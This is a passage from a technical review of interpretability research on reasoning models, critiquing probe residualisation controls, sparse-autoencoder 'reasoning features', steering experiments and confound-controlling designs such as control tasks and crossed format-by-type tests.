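| Hidden states | 4 and 6 | 9 and 11 |
| Average | 5 | 10 |
| After subtraction | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

A regression whose only input is the question's benchmark can do no better than predict that benchmark's average. Subtracting this prediction moves both benchmarks' averages to zero, and the two classes become identical.

The subtraction removes the gap of 5 whatever caused it. The gap could come entirely from the layout of the questions, entirely from a real difference in how the model approaches deduction and abduction, or from both, with layout accounting for 3 and reasoning for 2. The numbers left over are −1 and 1 in each case. The subtraction would remove even a perfectly clear internal signal for "this needs deduction", because every deductive question comes from LogiQA.

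### Why the probe had to fail

A linear probe gives each hidden state h a score, wh + b, so the average score of a class equals the score of its average hidden state. If two classes have the same average hidden state, they get the same average score, whatever the probe's weights are. In the example, the scores are b − w and b + w for both classes.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from hidden states, proves the general result that when all classes have the same average hidden state, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected error than one that ignores its input, provided the measure of error is convex. This applies to logistic regression, the kind of linear probe in this experiment, because it is trained with a convex measure of error. With three classes of equal size, the best such probe gives each class a probability of one third and is right a third of the time.

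Classification accuracy is not a convex measure, so a linear rule can sometimes beat chance even when two classes have the same average. Suppose one class has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 and the other has 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, but the rule "positive means the first class" gets six of eight right. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its training loss is lowest when the weight is zero. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a brain-imaging study, notes that a linear classifier can also sometimes distinguish two conditions with the same average because their noise has a different structure.

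Ridge regression shrinks its predictions slightly, so some of the gap between the averages remains, though this remainder would be very small with 250 questions per benchmark and a typical penalty. A probe can also still memorise its training examples after the subtraction, but this will not help it on the held-out questions.

A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group whose members helped develop LEACE, shows that the residuals from an ordinary regression of hidden states on a label are, apart from a constant shift, the smallest edit that hides the label from every linear classifier. Regressing out a label, as this control does, therefore erases it. The fall to 33.5% confirms that the erasure worked, but doesn't show what the erased information was about.

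The edit may not hide the label from more flexible classifiers. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, deep neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the label better than networks trained on the original data. The subtraction depends on the label, so it can leave new traces of the label in the data.

The other two variables in the regression do not solve the problem. The number of options adds no information, since the benchmark already determines it. The model writes its response after the researchers record the hidden state, so response length is not part of the question's format. If deduction takes the model more steps than abduction, removing whatever predicts length also removes part of the difference in reasoning.

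The subtraction also leaves most of the geometry in place. TwoNN uses only the distances between points, and moving every point in a cluster by the same amount doesn't change those distances. The three intrinsic dimensions should therefore change only slightly, because of the removal of response length. Sahoo and colleagues write that format explains all the geometric properties they measured. It may well explain the dimensions, but the residual analysis doesn't test this.

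### What the study establishes

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their limitations, where they call the residual analysis "conservative" and say that including the benchmark can explain nearly all the variance, "potentially removing genuine signal alongside format information". The analysis would be conservative if the probe had survived the subtraction, because a signal that remains after such a severe control is convincing. But the probe did not survive, and a control that removes too much favours the conclusion that no signal exists.

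One proposal for future work is to remove only the differences in option count and response length. On these benchmarks, the probe would probably stay close to 100%, because it could already separate LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though both have four options. That result would not show whether the remaining difference came from vocabulary or reasoning.

The experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that format and type of reasoning cannot be separated when each type comes from a single benchmark. Soneson and colleagues describe a similar problem in a cancer study where all stage III patients are women and all stage II patients are men, so no later analysis of those patients can separate the effect of stage from the effect of sex. The Qwen3-14B experiment does not show that the model lacks internal structure specific to each type of reasoning. Testing that would require questions in which the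 type of reasoning varies independently of the format.

A format confound can hide a usable signal as well as create a false one. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. When all the test questions in training had a benchmark layout and all the requests were free text, the probe mistook 94.5% of requests rewritten in a benchmark layout for tests. When the training data included both layouts for both classes, the error fell to 7.2%. The second probe may still have recognised the questions' source datasets, but its result shows that a probe's reliance on layout does not rule out other information in the hidden states.

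Sahoo and colleagues recommend residual analysis as a standard control for probes. It can be informative when format and label overlap only partly, because some of the difference between the classes remains after the subtraction. When they coincide completely, the analysis will reduce the accuracy of any linear probe to about chance, even if the probe had detected the reasoning the researcher was looking for.

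### Whether the written reasoning differs

Sahoo and colleagues offer two further experiments that don't depend on residualisation as independent support. In one, they tested whether the model's written reasoning matched the intended type. They wrote a short description of each type, which mentions applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion for deductive reasoning, generalising from examples for inductive, and weighing competing explanations for abductive. They used the model's last-layer hidden states to turn the descriptions and the model's responses into vectors, then assigned each response to the description whose vector was at the smallest angle to its own.

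The assigned type matched the intended one in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues call this only slightly above chance and infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. The difference is small, but it is not a fluke. If all 750 responses entered the calculation, the standard error of the guessing rate is

√(1/3 × 2/3 / 750) = 1.7 percentage points

The result is 9.2 points above guessing, or more than five standard errors, so this method can detect a difference between responses to different benchmarks. That difference need not be about reasoning. The vocabulary of a response about a science question may be enough to make it resemble one description more than another.

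A more basic problem with inferring a uniform strategy is that nobody knows how accurate the method is. The result would be the same if the model used deduction on every LogiQA question, induction on every ARC question and abduction on every αNLI question, but the comparison with the descriptions recognised the type correctly only 42.5% of the time. Testing the method on responses that people had already classified would show how far the score can be trusted. Sahoo and colleagues accept that the descriptions may miss subtle differences and suggest counting specific moves instead, such as explicit syllogisms or eliminated hypotheses.

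The prompt may also have made the responses more alike. Its instructions to treat every question as a logical reasoning problem and to work step by step could produce a similar style of text even where the model's processing differed.

### Steering fifteen questions

The remaining experiment tested whether the separation between the clusters affects what the model does. Sahoo and colleagues steered the model at layer 32 along the difference between the average hidden states of two types. To choose the strength, they tried 15 values on five questions and kept the largest that left the text coherent. They then steered the model on questions it had answered wrongly and counted how many it now got right.

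Steering corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions at the same strength. Some corrections will be luck, since a model guessing at random would get a quarter of the four-option questions and half of the two-option questions right.

The p-value comes from counting how many of the N random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. Calling this number k,

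p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

The reported p of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions matched or beat the chosen one, since (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. The smallest possible p was 1 / 21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to beat every random one to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experiment used at most 15 questions, which would have made it hard to distinguish steering from a random push. With 15 questions, steering's 40.0% repair rate is six answers and the random pushes' 31.7% is an average of 4.75, a difference of little more than one question. Six successes in 15 are compatible with a true repair rate between about 16% and 68%. It is therefore unlikely that steering repairs, say, four wrong answers in five, but it could still repair twice as many as a random push.

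A random control can give a much clearer result when the effect and the sample are large. In *LEACE*, erasing random directions from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model left its prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text, while erasing information about parts of speech raised it to 1.73. The test used about four million tokens.

Whether a wrong answer gets corrected is also an odd measure of whether the type of reasoning has changed. Sahoo and colleagues chose questions on which the model's response already matched the type they were steering away from, and pushed the model toward the type most common among correct answers. For a LogiQA question, this could mean pushing it from deduction toward induction. There is no particular reason why a successful push should improve the answer. Checking whether the written reasoning changed type would be more direct, but on this they report only that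 the chosen and random directions had "comparable" effects.

The direction is the difference between the model's average hidden states on two benchmarks, so it combines everything that distinguishes them, including their format. If most of it encodes layout and a small part encodes reasoning, adding it to a hidden state mainly makes a question look as if it came from the other benchmark. If adding it failed to produce the expected change, that would not show that the reasoning part has no effect.

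Sahoo and colleagues also added two steering vectors at once, each pointing toward a different type. The model's output collapsed in every trial, as it did with ten pairs of random vectors. They take this to confirm that the size of the push matters and its direction does not. But if both kinds of pair always make the output collapse, the experiment can't show whether direction matters.

The choice of layer may have weakened the steering too. The researchers steered at layer 32 because the probe was most accurate there, but this left the model only eight layers to act on the change. In an appendix, they report that steering at earlier layers shifted the type of reasoning more, though again no more than random directions did. A label may matter most at a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. When *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time in BERT,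 an older language model, the largest effect came at layer 11, although earlier work found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

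## Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to typical reasoning words?

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it cannot pick up a benchmark label the way the probe on Qwen3-14B did. Researchers label features as "reasoning" afterwards, usually by running a model on written reasoning and on ordinary text and keeping the features whose activation differs most. But written reasoning also uses words like "wait", "but" and "let me" more often, so a feature that detects only such words would pass this selection.

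### How features get the label

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make one of the strongest claims to have found reasoning features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states from layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which about 85 are active at once on average, and its reconstructions captured 84.2% of the variance in the hidden states.

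To find the features involved in reasoning, the researchers compared R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words that R1 used much more often and that suggest deliberation, like "perhaps" or "alternatively". A feature scored highly if it responded to many of the ten words and was more active near them (from two tokens before to three tokens after) than elsewhere. They inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 whose activations seemed to fit uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

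This selection starts from words, so it cannot show that the features detect anything more than words. The case for reasoning rests mainly on steering. Galichin and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, at twice its maximum activation, and measured accuracy by majority vote over four responses. The table shows four of the features, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens:

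| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is four more correct answers out of 30. If steering changed four answers, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would improve one time in 16, and this was the best result from ten features. The gains on MATH-500 are probably too high as well, because Galichin and colleagues had chosen nine of the ten features for improving accuracy on that benchmark. They compared steering only with no steering, so the table doesn't show whether features unrelated to reasoning would have done equally well.

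Accuracy and longer reasoning are also less closely linked than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 2.2% gain and 20.5% longer reasoning traces, but the gain comes from feature 4395 and the longer traces from feature 16778. Feature 61104, which helped most on AIME, shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model, which had not yet been trained on reasoning. An autoencoder fitted to the base model's activations on ordinary text contained none of them, and adding reasoning text raised this to 4%. When both the reasoning model and reasoning text were used, 51–60% appeared. This is some evidence against the view that the features respond only to particular words, since the base model also processes the word "wait". However, they counted a feature as present only if its direction closely matched the original,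 and training could have rotated the direction that represents a word.

Steering has also changed reasoning behaviour without sparse autoencoders. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) took three models distilled from R1, averaged their hidden states around sentences that GPT-4o had labelled as backtracking, and subtracted the average over all the data. Adding this vector made the models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The researchers avoided early layers, where the vectors closely resembled those of individual tokens. But they measured how much of the text showed the behaviour, not whether answers improved, and a model that writes "wait, let me try another way" more often might score higher on this measure without using the second attempt.

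### Why sparsity could favour "wait"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the method itself may favour cue words. An autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activation of its features. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the features point at right angles to each other. If a hidden state has a component x along some feature, and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best activation for that feature is

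z = sign(x) × max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

The penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. A cue such as "wait" looks much the same in every chain of thought, so it might contribute a component of 1 along a single direction. The rest of the reasoning varies in wording, order and content. Suppose its contribution also has length 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, with a component of 0.1 along each. If λ/2 is 0.3, the penalty reduces the cue's component to 0.7 and sets the other 100 to zero.

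Ma and colleagues analyse a version in which the small components vary at random, so a few exceed the threshold. With these numbers, about 0.04% of the varied part's squared length would remain on average, compared with 49% of the cue's. They prove that the share of the varied part that remains falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, and derive a similar limit for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

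The argument explains why an autoencoder would capture something stable rather than something varied, but it depends on the assumption that the stable part is a word. If backtracking had its own consistent direction regardless of wording, the same formula would preserve that direction. Whether such a direction exists is an empirical question, and Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

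### Three criteria and a hundred candidates

They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all of these criteria:

- *Reasoning specificity:* it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation:* it does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
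- *Semantic invariance:* it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style but keeps the logic.

To find candidates that meet the first criterion, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 extracts of up to 64 tokens from a set of written reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They used two sets of reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems (s1K-1.1) and one on general questions. For each extract they recorded a feature's highest activation at any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

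d = (m_R − m_N) / s

Here m_R and m_N are the feature's average scores on reasoning and non-reasoning text. The pooled standard deviation s combines the spread within the two groups, s_R and s_N, according to their sizes, n_R and n_N:

s = √[((n_R − 1)s_R² + (n_N − 1)s_N²) / (n_R + n_N − 2)]

If a feature averages 3 on reasoning and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both, then d = (3 − 1) / 2.5 = 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

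A high d is ambiguous for the same reason as the probe accuracy in the Qwen3-14B experiment. Mathematics solutions differ from general web text in subject and vocabulary as well as in reasoning. A feature for reasoning in general should also have been a candidate on both mathematics and the general questions, but for the same Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from mathematics were.

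### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into extracts from the Pile. They inserted them in eight ways, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text or adding a three-word phrase. They then recalculated d between 500 extracts with the insertion and 500 without it, and classified each candidate by its strongest response.

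The main experiments covered 14 configurations (combinations of model, layer and dataset), with 100 candidates in each. They used two Gemma 3 models and the distilled Llama model with the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues:

| Class | Effect of insertion | Range over configurations | Share of all 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d ≥ 0.8, p < 0.01 | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6–16% | 12% |
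| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 10–55% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that 45–90% of candidate features activated after a few tokens were inserted, across 22 configurations. That range adds the first three classes together and comes from only the 14 main configurations. Including the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features, widens it to 43–96%.

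Results in the weak class need cautious interpretation because the effects can be small. If activations follow a bell curve, a random extract with the insertion scores higher than a random one without it 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and 71% of the time at d = 0.8, compared with 50% if the insertion had no effect. The 44% in the strict class are therefore the strongest evidence that words alone can activate these features.

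In some models, inserting a few typical reasoning words had a larger effect on the candidate features than actual reasoning did. At layer 27 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, candidates from the mathematics set separated reasoning from ordinary text with an average d of 0.89, while inserting the words produced an average of 1.47. In the two older Gemma 2 models, only 1–8% of candidates were strictly token-driven. Insertion gave an average d below 0.3 in these models, while the same candidates separated reasoning from ordinary text with averages of 0.60 to 0.76, so a few inserted words account for little of that separation.

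Averages can also hide how uneven the effect is. At layer 22 of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on mathematical reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the last two as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion raised the median only about a third as much as reasoning did. This configuration also had the largest number of context-dependent candidates among the 14 main configurations.

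Ma and colleagues score each extract by a feature's highest activation, so a single word can determine the score. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on each of three inserted words and 0 on the other 61 tokens. Its maximum is 8, but its average is 24 / 64 = 0.375. They chose the maximum because it depends less on the length of the text and on repeated words. It suits a feature that activates briefly, for example when the reasoning changes course. However, it doesn't reflect whether a feature stays moderately active throughout a deduction, and one high activation is enough to make a feature look responsive to inserted words.

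Even a strict token-driven result shows only that the words are sufficient to activate the feature. This experiment does not test whether the feature also responds to reasoning that contains none of them. Activation on an inserted "wait" is also not necessarily a mistake. The word often precedes a revision, so a feature that represents an upcoming revision could reasonably activate on it, even if no revision follows.

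### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the candidate features that hardly responded to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's most activating words and passages, and it proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that fitted its proposal but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases, meant to keep the meaning, of the feature's most activating reasoning passages.

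A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum seen on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The procedure stopped after finding at least three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature as genuine or not, based on all the evidence.

Gemini judged that none of the 248 features in the main experiments, nor any of another 126 in the additional ones, were genuine reasoning features. One feature of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was active on a passage where a narrator says they need to examine the numbers, notes that Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and concludes that they must subtract. It was inactive on an impersonal explanation of the same subtraction, but active on a text about stocking a break room that used the words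 "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly" together with "I", "first" and "next". Gemini concluded that the feature detects this style of first-person narration.

The sticker paraphrase is a good test because it keeps the inference. Other paraphrases removed reasoning as well as style. For the same feature, a passage in which the narrator considers where AI research is most active became a statement that generative AI is advancing quickly. The paraphrase keeps the conclusion but no longer describes anyone working it out, so inactivity might be the correct response for a reasoning feature.

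Some false positives are debatable too. Another feature was active on advice that hikers who want to cross a mountain pass safely must first get over a steep ridge. Ma and colleagues count this as non-reasoning text, but working out the steps that a goal requires is a kind of practical reasoning. Whether this is a false positive depends on how broadly one defines reasoning.

An adaptive search might find three failures of each kind for almost any feature, even one with an uncontroversial meaning such as "this text is in French". Ma and colleagues don't describe trying this on such a feature, so it is hard to know how demanding the test is. However, they report that three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, after at most ten attempts of each kind. At least three in ten attempts in those searches must have succeeded, which is too many to dismiss as rare exceptions.

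### Steering the candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with its top three mathematics candidates, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues:

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which fits only feature 578. Steering feature 1053 reduced correct GPQA-Diamond answers from 75 to 27 out of 198. That is 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. If so, steering disrupted the output, and the drop is weak evidence about whether the feature had a role in reasoning.

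These results don't refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported. Galichin and colleagues steered a reasoning model, had tried several strengths to find a range that did little damage, and chose most of their features because they improved accuracy. Ma and colleagues steered a different model with the three features that ranked highest by d. They argue that even where steering helps, it may just make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may respond to the word by checking its work. The feature would then be useful for steering the model even though it didn't represent the checking.

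*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses the logit lens to check whether steering vectors that induce backtracking directly raise the probability of backtracking words such as "wait". Vectors from a base model did not point toward these words, yet they made the version trained for reasoning backtrack. Vectors from later layers did point toward them but worked less well. This is evidence against the simplest word-level explanation, though a vector could still make "wait" more likely indirectly, through its effect on later layers. The finding also concerns steering vectors, so it doesn't rule out that a particular autoencoder feature responds only to typical reasoning words.

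### What the criteria leave open

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They accept that a feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features. Suppose one feature is active for backtracking in algebra, another in code and a third in everyday plans. Each would fail as a general backtracking feature, but a classifier that used all three could detect backtracking well.

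Their criteria are also strict in requiring a feature to ignore style completely. Few concepts in a network trained on text would pass, because meaning and wording are correlated in text. A feature that is twice as active on real backtracking as on a stray "wait" would be imperfect but still informative to someone monitoring the model. Labeling each feature either "genuine" or "confound" leaves out this partial usefulness.

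They also tested the 46 features from Galichin and colleagues only indirectly. They used the same autoencoder but selected candidates by d, and did not report how many of the 46 were among them. On that autoencoder, 25–46% of their candidates were strictly token-driven, and Gemini judged none of the 40 context-dependent candidates it examined to be genuine. Running the paraphrase test on the 46 would be more direct. Those features were chosen for their activity around ten words, so they may well be word detectors.

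The models in these tests were also reading short extracts from existing datasets, not solving problems. A feature for the model's own deliberation might not activate when the model reads 64 tokens of someone else's solution. The contrast would then select features that respond to the wording and style of written reasoning, and might miss the features most relevant to whether a model is genuinely reasoning.

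### Recognising backtracking without the cue words

Building on these findings, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Token Scale* that ordinary autoencoders favour surface details because they have to reconstruct every token separately. Their alternative, Mean-Chunk, averages the hidden states over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reconstruct the average. They trained it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared it with two token-level autoencoders trained on the same layer and text, with the same number of features.

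For each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction, the researchers chose one feature and fixed the activation level that would count as detection. They then tested each feature on rewritten passages. Some expressed the reasoning without its usual verbal cues, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Others used the cue words where there was no reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

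With the cues removed, the Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from both token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. Wang and colleagues also report that Mean-Chunk features mostly stayed inactive when only the cues were present. One of the token-level autoencoders did best on the original passages, which included the cues.

The result, from a different model and test, supports Ma and colleagues' warning about token-level features. It also counts against the stronger conclusion that the model represents only the words. All the autoencoders worked on hidden states from the same layer, so that layer contained the information that separates cue-free backtracking from other text, even though the token-level features for backtracking missed it. However, the model was only reading about a change of plan in these passages, and a feature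 that recognises such a description may not be active when the model abandons its own approach.

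## Which internal signals remain when wording, length and format are controlled?

Testing a backtracking feature on passages without words like "wait" rules out the explanation that it succeeds by responding to those words. A signal can also come from the flexibility of the probe, the length or position of the text, or its format, so researchers need a different control for each.

### Random labels and selectivity

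Control tasks, which give words random labels, test how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, drew one of 45 grammatical categories at random for each distinct word. On hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, selectivity (accuracy on the real categories minus accuracy on the random ones) was:

- *Linear probe:* 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points
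- *Probe with one hidden layer:* 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points

The more flexible probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learned random labels almost as well as grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but it was more selective on the second, at 31.4 points. The first layer may have scored slightly higher only because words are easier to recognise there.

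Hewitt and Liang attribute a probe's accuracy on random labels to the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based method got 74.5% of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Hidden states encode which word is present, which makes the random labels easier to learn, so accuracy on them reflects the hidden states as well as the probe.

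When format coincides with the label, a probe can achieve high selectivity by detecting format alone, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. If Sahoo and colleagues had given each of their 750 questions a random label, a probe would have got about a third of the unseen questions right. Selectivity would then have been 100 − 33 = 67 points, even if the probe had detected only the format.

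A control task can test for other shortcuts if its labels preserve them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will work when copied into another run of the model. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. For example, if 80% of copies from an early position and 20% from a late one succeeded, with equal numbers of copies from each, a probe that detected only the position would have an AUC of 0.80.

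The paper's control shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so the position-only probe in this example would still score about 0.80 and its selectivity would be about zero. The real probes detected more than position, since their selectivity was positive in all 50 cases and averaged 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

### Text-only classifiers and matching

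Researchers can measure how much of a probe's accuracy the wording could explain by training a second classifier on the text alone. This classifier often uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that appear in few texts. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond vocabulary.

However, beating a word-count baseline such as TF-IDF is a modest result. A probe that does so may have picked up the meaning of a sentence, which any human reader could also understand. In principle, a sufficiently capable reader could match any probe, because the model computes its hidden states from the same text.

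Researchers can match groups of questions on a feature such as length before training a probe, so that the groups differ less on that feature. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared mathematics problems from MATH-500 with factual questions from PopQA, and found that the number of tokens alone identified the type of question with 96.5% accuracy. Pairing questions of almost equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the groups in bins ten tokens wide, which produced 400 questions. Length alone still identified the type with 64.8% accuracy, which is better than guessing, so matching reduced the length difference but did not remove it.

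Comparing several runs of a model on the same question holds the question's format, topic and difficulty constant. This works for anything that varies between runs, such as whether the model corrects itself, but not for properties of the question, such as whether it calls for deduction.

### A crossed design

For properties of the question, researchers need every type of reasoning to appear in every format. Suppose that they have deductive and abductive questions, and write each kind both as multiple choice and as free text. They train a probe on two of the four combinations and test it on the other two:

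| | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Training | Test |
| Abduction | Test | Training |

In training, every multiple-choice question is deductive and every free-text question is abductive, so a probe can succeed by learning either the reasoning type or the format. The test reverses this pairing, so a probe that has learned only the format mislabels every question and scores 0%, while a probe that has learned only the type scores 100%.

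Most probes will probably use both. Let t be 1 for deduction and −1 for abduction, and f be 1 for multiple choice and −1 for free text. A linear probe that uses both computes

score = αt + βf

and predicts deduction when the score is positive. In training f = t, so the score is (α + β)t, and any positive weights give perfect accuracy. In the test f = −t, so the score is (α − β)t. The probe is always right if α is larger than β and always wrong if β is larger. With weights of 2 for type and 3 for format it would score 0%, even though it had learned something about the type.

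A low score therefore shows which cue the probe relied on, but the other cue may still be present in the hidden states. Researchers can look for it by training a new probe on equal numbers of all four combinations of format and type. Format then no longer predicts type, so a probe that detects only format will be right half the time. Devbunova's probes for test questions improved greatly after this kind of change to the training data.

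Rewriting the questions is the difficult part, because a new format may also change the reasoning. For example, adding answer options to a free-text problem may allow the model to eliminate wrong answers instead of deriving the right one. Testing each question type in each format also leaves topic and vocabulary uncontrolled. If all the deductive questions are about seating plans, a probe that detects only seating plans will pass the test.

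### When further reasoning becomes redundant

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, looked for the point where a model has solved a problem and further reasoning is redundant. They had GPT-4o divide solutions to MATH-500 problems into separate attempts and check each answer, and placed the boundary at the end of the first correct attempt. From 61 solutions they took the last 20 tokens before the boundary and the first 20 after it. They then trained linear classifiers to tell the two groups apart, using hidden states from layer 32 of Qwen3-8B or simpler information:

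| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position and length of the text only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states with position and length removed | 86.4% |
| Hidden states around a boundary in the wrong place | 48.5% |
| Single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens | 63.4% |
| Hidden states with these word features removed | 84.6% |

The last row uses residualisation, which is informative here because the removed features only partly predict the label, unlike in the Qwen3-14B experiment. The position control is less demanding than it looks, since tokens on either side of a boundary have almost the same position. The misplaced boundary is a better test because it shows that the hidden states change at the boundary itself rather than just drifting as the text goes on.

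The word classifier uses at most two tokens at a time, whereas a hidden state can reflect all the preceding text. A sentence such as "So the answer is 12" marks the end of an attempt, and the probe might have detected only that an attempt had ended. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore compared the ends of correct and incorrect attempts, which use similar phrases. The probe's average score was 0.80 after a first correct solution and 0.36 after an incorrect one, with an AUC of 0.89.

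A probe trained specifically to separate correct from incorrect endings reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for the word classifier. However, only 29 of the 725 endings were incorrect, so the word classifier had very few examples from which to learn which words go with failure. In the 11 solutions that contained a failure followed by a success, the probe's AUC was 0.85. This comparison controls for the problem but not for position, because the incorrect attempt always came first.

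Another model, QwQ, wrote all these solutions, and Qwen3-8B only read them. The result is therefore evidence that Qwen3-8B encodes whether a solution it is reading has just reached the right answer. This signal may simply reflect a match with an answer that Qwen3-8B already encodes.

The researchers then built a detector to stop models while they were writing their own solutions. The first attempt was correct in 273 of the 284 training solutions, so a detector could have learned that every second attempt is redundant. They therefore added examples in which a wrong attempt comes before a correct one. This keeps attempt number from always matching the label, much as a crossed design keeps format from always matching type.

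Across five models and five benchmarks, the detector shortened responses by 28–77%, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of the unmodified model in 22 of the 25 combinations. Some of the accuracy gains may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, Qwen3-8B improved from 37.9% to 44.6%, but its responses without the detector averaged 5,791 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before giving an answer. These results show that the signal is useful for deciding when to stop a model, but not that the model itself uses it.

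### The same token in different kinds of step

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested whether hidden states distinguish between kinds of step in a mathematical solution. They used eight kinds, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, deducing a conclusion and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the steps in solutions by three models, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's hidden states. They report average AUCs for recognising each kind of step, and two of the models have complete comparisons:

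| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Wording is highly informative, but the hidden states add information beyond it. The advantage over wording was smaller for the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.041. The classifiers also did well on steps whose vocabulary was typical of a different kind of step, with AUCs of 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen3-8B classifier reached 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond without retraining, so its performance was not limited to the problems it was trained on.

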